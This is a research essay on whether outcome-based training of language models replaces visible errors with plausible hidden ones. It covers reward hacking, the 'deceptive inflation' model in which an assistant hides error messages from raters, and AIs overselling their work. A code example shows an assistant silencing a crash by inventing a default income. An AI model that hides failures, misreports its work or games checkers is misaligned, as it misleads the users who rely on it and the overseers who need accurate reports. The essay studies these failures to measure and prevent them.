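# Does outcome-based training replace visible errors with plausible hidden ones?

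## Loud errors, quiet errors and how training could trade one for the other

Language models are programs that generate text, including computer code. Developers first train them to predict large amounts of existing writing, then reward them for outputs that pass a check, such as a set of software tests, an answer key or the approval of a human rater. If crashes, refusals and gibberish become rarer during this second stage, the model may be getting more things right, or it may still be getting them wrong in ways that the check does not catch. Nobody can tell which from the pass rate alone, and the difference matters a lot to anyone who relies on the output.

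A small program illustrates the problem. It computes the average income in a table of survey responses:

```python
def average_income(table):
    return table["income"].mean()
```

One month the survey file arrives without an income column. The program stops with an error message that names the missing column, and the analyst who ran it knows at once that the file is incomplete. Suppose the analyst asks an AI assistant to fix the crash and gets this back:

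```python
def average_income(table):
    if "income" not in table:
        table["income"] = 40000
    return table["income"].mean()
```

The new version no longer crashes. For the incomplete file it returns an average of 40,000, a made-up number that the analyst has no particular reason to doubt. (Real coding assistants do sometimes repair a crash in this way.)

The crash is a *loud error*, a failure that the person relying on the output notices without extra checking. Refusals, failed tests and gibberish are also loud, as is *abstention*, where a model declines to answer or responds "I don't know". The invented average is a *quiet error*, a wrong output that passes the check in use and looks correct to the person relying on it.

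The *checker* is whatever decides whether an output passes. It can be a test suite, an answer key, another AI model or a person. An error is quiet only relative to a particular checker. The second version would fail loudly on a test that fed it an incomplete file and expected an error message. An analyst who knew that nobody in the survey earns more than 25,000 would also notice the error.

### Rewarding what passes

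The further training is often reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for a prompt, each output gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a key or running tests, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains its two steps. Developers first train a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts which of two texts a human rater would prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. The reward model can repeat the raters' mistakes and make some of its own.

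Both methods are usually *outcome-based training*, which rewards a final result that the checker accepts, whatever steps led to it. *Process-based training* rewards the individual steps. A pupil who reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks under outcome-based marking, but loses some under process-based marking if the marker spots the mistakes.

Most checkers are proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a gap between the checker and what people wanted. The invented average would be an example if a developer had rewarded the assistant for code that runs without an error message. Some quiet errors are not reward hacking, such as an ordinary bug that the tests happen to miss, but they earn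 the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a mathematical study of training with a faulty checker, therefore uses "hack" for any wrong output that the checker accepts.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how AI could go badly wrong, is an early statement of the worry. Christiano argued that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. In one of his examples, law enforcement aims for few complaints and a strong reported sense of security. It could achieve both by preventing crime, but Christiano expected that it would eventually do so by suppressing complaints and "hiding information about law enforcement failures", which would turn loud errors into quiet ones across a society. The essay is a forecast with no experiment behind it, and Christiano thought that people would manage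 to repair the proxies for a while. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* makes a more mundane complaint that existing systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems and make sloppy results look good, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a version of this worry mathematically. In their simplest example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can hide error messages from the user. A human rater compares the logs of two failed installations, one with visible errors and one with hidden errors. If the rater assumes that a clean log probably means success, the hidden failure gets the better rating, and training on such ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for behaviour that appears to earn more reward than it really does. They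 proved that when raters see only part of what happened, a policy (a way of behaving) that is best by the ratings but not truly best must show deceptive inflation, give up some real reward to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It concerns the incentive, and does not measure how often real outputs fool real raters.

### Three ways to count

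Suppose training removes most of a model's loud errors. Whether quiet errors have taken their place depends on what one divides by:

- The *quiet share* is quiet errors divided by all errors, loud and quiet.
- The *quiet rate* is quiet errors divided by all outputs.
- The *risk of an accepted output* is quiet errors divided by all outputs the checker accepts, correct or not.

A hypothetical model produces 50 correct outputs, 40 loud errors and 10 quiet errors in every hundred. Training it could have two different results.

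| | Correct | Loud | Quiet | Quiet share | Quiet rate | Risk of an accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 10% | 16.7% |
| After, case A | 85 | 7 | 8 | 53% | 8% | 8.6% |
| After, case B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 87.5% | 35% | 36.8% |

In case A, most of the model's remaining errors are quiet, up from a fifth. But there are fewer quiet errors than before, and an accepted output is about half as likely to be wrong. The quiet share rose only because loud errors fell faster than quiet ones. In case B, the quiet share, the number of quiet errors and the chance that an accepted output is wrong all rise, and a user who trusts whatever passes will be wrong more than one time in three. During training the developer sees only the pass rate, which is 93% in case A and 95% in case B, so case B looks slightly better.

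For someone who acts on every accepted output, the risk of an accepted output is probably the figure that matters most. The quiet share measures only how likely a mistake is to go unnoticed once the model has made it. When the checker alone decides what counts as loud, the quiet share equals the checker's *false positive rate*, the proportion of wrong outputs that it accepts.

### What an ideal optimiser would do

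Whether reward pushes a model towards case A or case B is partly a mathematical question, and training that works perfectly is a good place to start.

Developers who use RLHF seldom maximise the reward alone. A model that did so might exploit errors in the reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Korbak and colleagues add another reason: even with a flawless reward, the ideal result would be a model that produces nothing except its highest-scoring text. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $p_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting model gives output $y$ to some prompt, $p(y)$ for the probability under the new model, $r(y)$ for the reward and $b$ for the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

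$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)\;-\;b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Now define a new distribution,

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/b},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $p^*$ into the objective turns it into $b\log Z$ minus $b$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$. The model has no influence on $b\log Z$. The best it can do is bring the divergence to zero, which means that the ideal policy is $p^*$ itself. The formula is the same for human feedback and for verifiable rewards, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, because only the source of $r$ differs.

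If the checker gives a reward of 1 to everything it accepts and 0 to everything else, each accepted output gains weight by the same factor, $e^{1/b}$, whether it is correct or a quiet error. For the model with 50 correct, 40 loud and 10 quiet outputs, assuming for the moment that they all answer a single prompt, a penalty of $b=1$ leads to roughly 67 correct, 20 loud and 13 quiet. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that the starting model could already produce, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes. The result is about 83 correct, 0 loud and 17 quiet.

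The three measures diverge here. The quiet share rises to 100% because no loud errors remain. The quiet rate rises from 10% to 16.7%. The risk of an accepted output stays at 16.7% because the ratio of correct outputs to quiet errors stays at five to one. On a single prompt, the ideal optimiser therefore replaces about 33 of the 40 loud errors with correct outputs and about 7 with quiet errors.

With more than one prompt, training can change the overall risk that an accepted output is wrong, even if the risk on each prompt stays the same. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, and the starting model gets them right 90% of the time and fails loudly otherwise. The other half are too hard for it, so 90% of its attempts fail loudly and 10% are wrong answers that the checker accepts. Over all prompts, the checker accepts half of the outputs, and 10% of those are wrong. Strong optimisation raises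 acceptance to 100% on both halves, with all the easy prompts answered correctly and all the hard ones answered wrongly. The overall risk rises from 10% to 50%, although it is still 0% on each easy prompt and 100% on each hard one. Weaker optimisation raises it less; with $b=0.5$ the risk is about 31%.

Quiet errors increase because the checker's score has room to rise. There is hardly any room on easy prompts but a great deal on hard ones, where quiet errors are the only way to raise the score. If crashes and honest statements that the model could not do the task both earn zero, training eliminates both.

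Something similar happens in real data, without any training. With a yes-or-no reward, the limit of no penalty is exactly what one gets by drawing outputs from the starting model until the checker accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied that procedure on HumanEval, a collection of programming problems with rather limited tests. They drew 200 solutions per problem from each model and used a much larger set of hidden tests to find wrong solutions that had passed the original tests. On any one problem, trying again cannot change the chance that a passing solution is wrong. But across the collection, the proportion of wrong solutions among the passing ones rose with the number of attempts allowed. Problems tended to be either easy or hard, and the models passed the easy ones within a few attempts, so later passes were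 mostly on hard problems. The increase was steep for some models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, and gentle for others, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference. If accepting a wrong solution does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

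The formula only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give, so if the starting model has practically no correct answers to a hard prompt, the ideal policy has practically none either. Real training, however, adjusts parameters that all prompts share, and practice on problems of middling difficulty can teach a method that also solves harder ones. Once the model can solve the hard half of the prompts, the risk of an accepted output may well fall, as in case A. This is the best reason to doubt that the two-prompt example describes what usually happens, though arithmetic cannot establish how strong the effect is.

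Shared parameters can spread bad habits just as well. Moya and colleagues modelled training without the penalty, as a smooth movement in the direction that most increases acceptance. For each group of outputs, correct ($C$), loud ($L$) and quiet ($Q$), let $s$ be the direction in which the parameters must move to make that group more likely. If $q$ is the current risk of an accepted output, then the risk grows exactly when

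$$(s_Q-s_C)\cdot(s_C-s_L)\;+\;q\,\lVert s_Q-s_C\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over loud errors also favours quiet errors over correct outputs. Moya and colleagues call this term leakage, and when it is negative it works against quiet errors. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, other things equal, so quiet errors that are already common tend to become more common. In the simplest case, with one prompt and one possible output of each kind, whichever of the correct output and the quiet error starts out more likely gains on the other. A model that begins with 50 correct outputs and 10 quiet errors would then improve, while one that begins with 10 correct outputs and 50 quiet errors would get worse.

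The same study includes an experiment in which a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% quiet errors and 40% rejected answers. An ideal optimiser starting from that mixture would leave about half of the accepted answers correct. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The result shows that real training can do far worse than the ideal formula predicts, but the task was designed to mislead a tiny model, so it doesn't indicate how common such cases are.

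Rewards can also be graded instead of yes or no, and a reward model may score a persuasive wrong answer higher than a correct one. In the single-prompt example, suppose quiet errors score half a point more than correct answers, with $b=0.2$. The ratio of quiet errors to correct answers then grows by a factor of $e^{2.5}$, about 12, and the risk of an accepted output rises from 17% to 71%. The penalty limits this effect, but *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that several recent recipes for training reasoning models omit it.

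The pattern of a checker's mistakes matters more than their number. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums of decimal numbers using a checker with a known flaw, and measured their true accuracy with an exact checker. Random mistakes at moderate levels only slowed learning. When the flawed checker accepted near misses, it was soon accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and accuracy stalled below the level reached by training with the exact checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models put the word at the front and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy stalled too. When the accepted word was "python", they wrote Python-like code, made up a number as its output, and ended with accuracy close to zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these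 outcomes. A checker that accepted wrong answers only on one side of the true value led to collapse, while a two-sided version that accepted strictly more wrong answers led only to a plateau.

### Telling the explanations apart

Any rise in the share of quiet errors could also come from greater capability rather than from rewards, because more capable models may make subtler mistakes however developers train them. For example, a strong model might get a proof wrong only in a special case on the third page, instead of in the first line as a weak model would.

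Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found good evidence that models catch errors less often when a stronger model wrote the solution. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge all the others' solutions without seeing the answer key. The models differed in size, family and much else, so we cannot attribute the result to outcome-based training in particular.

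Stroebl and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. On programming problems, the solutions that passed the tests were less often wrong when they came from stronger models. The two studies used different checkers, which may explain part of the disagreement. But both findings can be true, because Zhou and colleagues measured how many of the wrong answers were accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues measured how many of the accepted answers were wrong. A stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch, but if it makes few enough of them, its accepted answers are still more likely to be right. This is case A again, and any training that makes a model more capable can produce it.

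A study can show that outcome-based training replaces loud errors with quiet ones only if it compares the same model before and after the training, because two different products, or two generations of one product, will differ in too many other ways.

It also needs a better checker than the one that supplied the reward. Moya and colleagues proved that training records cannot replace that better checker. Their argument compares two worlds in which the original checker gives identical verdicts, but everything it accepts is correct in one world and some of it is wrong in the other. Training responds only to the verdicts, so it leaves identical records in both worlds, and no analysis of those records can tell the worlds apart. Information about correctness has to come from elsewhere, which may be *held-out tests* that played no part in the reward and that the model cannot see, or experts who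 examine a sample of accepted outputs. The better checker will miss some errors too, so its count of quiet errors is usually a minimum.

A third requirement is a comparison with other training methods. Researchers could train the same starting model on examples of correct work, or with rewards for individual steps, until it is about as accurate as the outcome-trained model. If its remaining errors become just as quiet, greater ability is a likelier cause than the outcome-based reward.

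A single training run may also be too little evidence. Feng and colleagues took a small model that already tended to admit when its solution to an arithmetic puzzle had failed, and trained it 20 times with a reward that depended only on solving the puzzle. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, with an average of 63%. The starting model had admitted 68%, and ten runs ended above that level and ten below. A researcher who had trained the model only once could therefore have reported either a large fall or a large rise in the share of failures admitted.

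## Chat models that answer wrongly where earlier ones gave no answer

The first GPT-3 models often responded to a question with text that did not answer it. GPT-4 nearly always gave an answer, so when it did not have the right one, it usually gave a wrong one. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) documented this change. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who studied verification.) The evidence is dated, since the newest of the 32 models studied are from 2023. But they include nine pairs that share the same original training and differ in what the developers did afterwards, which is close to the before-and-after comparison that the question needs.

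### The models, the questions and the answers

Ten of the models came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the BLOOM series by BigScience, an open research project. Seventeen were *raw*, meaning they had only learned to predict text. Developers had fine-tuned the other fifteen to follow instructions and, in some cases, to behave safely.

Zhou and colleagues tested the models on five kinds of task. They also asked people how likely an average person would be to fail each question, and used the replies to rate the difficulty of all the questions on a single scale from 0 to 100.

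| Task | Questions | An example | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Add 24427 and 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams, 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | 50% |
| Geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city less than 98 km from Altea | 93% |
| Science, multiple choice | about 1,500 | What can shining a light through a diamond do? | 37% |
| Transforming information | 730 | Extract the domain from an email address | 39% |

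The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings, because a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" may succeed at "3913 + 92 =". This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to mark by hand, so they wrote pattern-matching rules to sort the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant group includes refusals on ethical grounds, statements that the model cannot answer, and any other text that isn't an answer.

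In all three families, the fine-tuned models were right more often than the raw ones, and their answers depended less on the wording. They were also wrong more often, because avoidance fell by more than correct answers rose. In the GPT series, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a fine-tuned model from 2022. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

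Zhou and colleagues found only weak signs that models avoid answering more often as questions get harder, which they should do if avoidance were a form of caution. These signs appeared, for instance, in the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science. The models also made mistakes on easy questions. Every LLaMA model got less than 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

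### A ratio that ignores correct answers

To summarise the change, the *Nature* study uses the ratio

$$\frac{i}{a+i},$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers and $a$ the number of avoidant ones. Zhou and colleagues call it *ultracrepidarianism*, after an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. If every wrong answer looks right to the user and every non-answer is obvious, this ratio is the quiet share. It was higher in larger models and higher again after fine-tuning.

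The ratio can be very misleading on its own because it leaves out correct answers. A model that answers 98 questions correctly and 2 wrongly, and never abstains, has a ratio of 100%. A model with 10 correct answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 abstentions has a ratio of 50%, though hardly anyone would prefer it. The main result in *Nature* still holds because incorrect answers also rose as a proportion of all answers.

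More recent figures show how far the measures can differ. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, medicine and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the same ratio, except that partly correct answers also count in the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a public leaderboard, continues the test with a harder set of questions from October 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores, and the final column leaves out partly correct answers.

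| Model | Correct | Ratio | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original questions* | | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| *Harder questions, v1.1* | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |

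Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 each answered about 22% of questions wrongly, but the ratio is 26% for Haiku and 69% for Fable. More than half of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about a quarter of Fable's, even though Fable faced harder questions. The ratio nevertheless makes Haiku look much safer. It is more informative when models are equally accurate. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were each right on 39% of questions, and GPT-5, which had the higher ratio, gave more wrong answers.

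### Whether people noticed the wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues ran a second study with human participants to see how many wrong answers people catch. They recruited people online, mostly without special expertise, and showed them questions with the models' outputs. The participants marked each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was to mark a wrong answer as correct.

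How often people made that mistake depended on the task as well as its difficulty. In addition, they were reliable only on easy sums. They did well over a wider range of anagrams, since anyone can compare the letters of the proposed word with those in the puzzle. In geography, science and the transformation tasks, no level of difficulty, even the easiest, had both few model errors and few people approving them. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers as a result, and they still often approved wrong ones. Futurism, a news site, reported that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time, but it did not separate wrong answers they accepted from right answers they rejected.

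So the ratio probably overstates the quiet share, and by different amounts for different tasks. If people approve 40% of a model's wrong answers and notice every non-answer, a ratio of 90% corresponds to a quiet share of 36%. The gap would be larger for anagrams.

The published breakdown is by difficulty and does not compare raw models with fine-tuned ones. It shows that people fail to notice many wrong answers, and that alone makes the loss of obvious non-answers a real disadvantage. It does not show whether fine-tuning also made each wrong answer more convincing, which later experiments with human raters tested directly.

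### What the fine-tuning consisted of

Larger models are usually also more heavily fine-tuned, so it is hard to tell whether size or fine-tuning changed the errors. The nine pairs help separate the two effects. Six pair a BLOOM model with its fine-tuned version, BLOOMz, and three pair a LLaMA-2 model with its chat version. Zhou and colleagues plotted these and other models against the amount of computation used in training. At similar amounts, fine-tuned models avoided questions much less than raw ones and gave many more wrong answers. Fine-tuning BLOOMz added at most about 2.4% to the models' training text, so a simple difference in scale cannot explain the gap.

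However, scale had a separate effect. Among the raw models, which developers had not yet trained with rewards, wrong answers became considerably more common as computation grew.

The pairs are much less useful for deciding whether outcome-based training caused the change. BLOOMz learned from a large mixture of tasks with worked responses, which is called multitask fine-tuning or instruction tuning. No human rater or reward model scored its outputs, yet it shows the same pattern as the other families. Six of the nine pairs therefore show that the change can happen without any outcome-based reward.

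The LLaMA-2 chat models went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Meta combined it with safety training and other methods, and the study includes no models from the stages in between. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, so it may have hidden part of the effect of the human feedback. That would fit the smaller change in that family, but the published comparison is not enough to check it.

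A sequence in the GPT series looks more promising. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and the best of the models' own outputs, and used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. The contrast is still blurred, because training on the best outputs already mildly rewards outcomes. OpenAI also did not disclose how much data or computation went into any of the three models, so other differences between them could matter.

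### Non-answers that were never caution

An even bigger difficulty is that much of the raw models' output labelled "avoidant" was text that nobody could interpret as an answer. A raw model continues a document, so after "Make the addition of 24427 and 7120" it might write the next exercise on an imaginary worksheet. That failure is easy to see, but it doesn't show whether the model could have recognised the limits of its knowledge.

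A hypothetical raw model answers only half of 100 questions, for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, and 40% of its answers are right. It gets 20 questions right and 30 wrong, and leaves 50 unanswered. If training changes only whether it answers, so that it now answers every time, it gets 40 right and 60 wrong. The number of wrong answers doubles, and their share of all wrong or missing answers rises from 37.5% to 100%, but the chance that a given answer is wrong stays at 60%. These changes don't show a loss of caution, since caution wasn't the reason the model left questions unanswered.

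Two results in the *Nature* study suggest that something like this explains a good part of the change. Raw GPT-3 and LLaMA models could solve some easy problems, but only with carefully chosen wordings, so their failure to follow instructions was hiding ability they already had. And when fine-tuned models avoided a question, they were more likely than raw models to say that they could not answer it. Zhou and colleagues consider this an improvement, but an inconsistent one that is too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

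The proportion of given answers that are wrong, $i/(c+i)$ where $c$ stands for correct answers, would be a better guide to the cause than $i/(a+i)$. If fine-tuning only taught the models to produce answers, this proportion should stay about the same, as in the example. If it taught them to guess when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know, the proportion should rise, since those would tend to be the questions they were worst at. Greater ability would lower it. These effects can cancel out, so even this measure would not identify the cause without a separate check of what the raw model could answer.

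Zhou and colleagues suggest that incentives played a part, because developers wanted high benchmark scores and models that looked diligent, and fine-tuning had usually penalised answers that hedged. This is a reasonable hypothesis, since a checker that gives no credit for abstaining favours guessing. But they did not train the same model with and without such a penalty, so their study doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

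### From repetition to invention

A rival explanation is that the change is a by-product of models getting stronger in general. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what language models do when they run out of knowledge. They call these responses *fallbacks* and distinguish repetition, degenerate text (the same pattern with small variations) and hallucination (plausible but false content). Repetition is usually easy to see, whereas an invented fact may be hard to detect, so a shift from repetition to hallucination makes errors harder to notice.

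Their main experiment forced models to run out of correct answers by asking for 25 items on each of 95 questions with short lists of correct answers, as in "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". In one example, a model listed the eight planets of the solar system, continued with Pluto and four asteroids or dwarf planets, and then repeated those four until the list was full. Models typically gave correct answers first, then false ones, then repetitions.

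Ivgi and colleagues then compared different models. The cleanest comparison used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same way. Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers and more invented ones, and repeated themselves less. The same shift occurred within a single model during its original training, which did not reward it for passing any check. After training on a few billion words or word fragments, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself. With further training, it gave more correct answers and more false ones.

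The researchers replaced the people in some questions with made-up names so that no answer could be correct, asking, for example, for 25 manga by an artist who does not exist. About 15% of the listed answers were hallucinations in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and over 30% in larger ones. The Pythia models never abstained. The trend remained when Ivgi and colleagues dropped the number from the ordinary trivia questions, which addresses the objection that asking for 25 items practically forces a model to invent some. On those questions, average repetitions fell from 16.4 in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while average hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

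Instruction tuning had a similar effect to increasing model size. Most instruction-tuned models repeated themselves less and hallucinated more than their raw versions, especially in the OLMo and Llama families, which had more fine-tuning than the tuned Pythia models. Nearly all the tuned models produced more hallucinations when told to list only facts they were sure of. The exception to the general pattern was Llama 3 70B, whose tuned version gave fewer false answers than its raw version because it often stopped early or changed the subject. The proportion of its answers that were false stayed about the same.

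The researchers also produced the shift without changing the model. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Raising the temperature of a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters reduced repetition and increased hallucination. It also reduced the number of correct answers, so in this case the less visible errors did not come from greater ability.

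Ivgi and colleagues did not isolate the effect of training on human preferences, and they note that such training might still teach models not to hallucinate. Their results concern recall of facts and may not carry over to code or long reasoning. Still, the results are good evidence that greater size, more pretraining and instruction tuning can each replace visible failures with invented content. We should therefore expect less gibberish from a chat model than from a raw model even if the final reward had no effect.

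The remaining question is narrower and concerns models that already follow instructions and sometimes admit that they do not know. If rewarding such a model for right answers makes it guess instead, instruction tuning and size alone cannot explain the change. Experiments on unanswerable questions come much closer to testing this effect of outcome-based training than either study here.

### Newer models

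The *Nature* paper immediately drew criticism for the age of the models it tested and its choice of tasks. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected comments from four academics. Andreas Kaltenbrunner thought the study was well done but pointed out that sums and anagrams are unusually hard for language models and that few people use chatbots for them. Pablo Haya Coll tried some of the published prompts on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed.

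Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had also looked at newer models, and were more pessimistic. Their supplementary document contains dozens of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The o1 models sometimes spent 50 to 140 seconds on a problem and then gave a wrong answer instead of saying that they could not solve it. O1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy", an error that a careful reader can spot. These hand-picked examples show that the behaviour persisted, but not how common it was, and the examples of missing abstention came from the hardest 1% of tasks. Haya Coll's informal test, which pointed the other way, has the same weakness.

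No one seems to have published a repeat of the five tasks on newer pairs of raw and fine-tuned models. The nearest substitute is the factual test by Jackson and colleagues, with the important difference that its instructions tell models to answer only when confident and to abstain otherwise. In 2025 most models made little use of that option. All but one of the 36 attempted at least 65% of the questions, and only three gave more correct answers than wrong ones.

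By late 2026 the results were more mixed. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon with a ratio of 4%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer in only 4% of the cases where it failed to give a right one. Gemini 4 Carbon had a ratio of 11% and gave more correct answers than any model had on the easier original questions. Claude Fable 5.1 was right more often than Carbon but also wrong more than four times as often. Models up to GPT-4 did shift from non-answers to wrong answers, but later models show that developers can reverse that shift, at least when the prompt invites abstention. Because the leaderboard compares finished products, it doesn't show whether rewards for correct answers hindered or helped the reversal.

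## Unanswerable questions after training on right answers

Unanswerable questions test the reward more cleanly than the ordinary questions on which chat models came to guess more and abstain less. When a model abstains less on ordinary questions, it may be answering some of them correctly instead. But when a question leaves out essential information, any definite answer is wrong, and abstaining is the right response rather than a visible error. A model that abstains less on such questions has therefore become worse at handling them, even if it has improved in other ways.

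Whether a wrong answer goes unnoticed depends on the person who asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. Someone who leaves out the weight has probably not realised that it matters, and may well accept a confident number.

### Why guessing pays

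*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" scores none. Guessing therefore has a higher average score whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the student is 99% sure that the guess is wrong.

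An exam can remove this incentive by deducting $c$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p-c(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p>c/(1+c)$. To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence $t$, the examiner sets $c/(1+c)=t$, which gives

$$c=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At a threshold of $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25=3$ points. A student who is 80% sure expects $0.8-3\times0.2=0.2$ points from answering and should answer, while one who is 60% sure expects $0.6-3\times0.4=-0.6$ and should leave the question blank. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake, since their formula gives 3. They propose that benchmarks state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adapt to it and people don't have to agree on a single correct penalty.

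Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained invented facts.

OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns show OpenAI's percentages. The last three show the results of applying the formula to those percentages, in points per hundred questions.

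| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No deduction | Deduct 1 ($t=0.5$) | Deduct 3 ($t=0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini. It answered 51 more questions per hundred but got only 2 more right. With any serious deduction for wrong answers, o4-mini scores far worse, although gpt-5-thinking-mini would also have scored better by abstaining every time. Neither model was told of a deduction, and either might have abstained more if it had been. Because the two are different products, the comparison illustrates what accuracy scores leave out but can't establish what caused the difference.

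Reasoning models do not always guess when they don't know the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes an earlier comparison in which o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might use their extra reasoning to recognise what they did not know. OpenAI's reasoning models have therefore gone from abstaining fairly often to hardly ever, and then back to abstaining fairly often.

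Rewards don't create all of these errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that a raw model must make some of them if it is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its error rate should be at least about the proportion of facts that appear only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but a reward that treats that answer as a failure discourages it.

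This argument about incentives is incomplete, because ordinary training on mathematics includes only problems that have answers. How the model responds to unanswerable problems depends on how far a habit learned on answerable ones carries over.

### Maths problems with a piece missing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this directly. They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of them to make them unanswerable. It could delete a key condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, refer to an object the problem never introduced, or remove the question itself. It could leave a problem unchanged if no edit would look natural.

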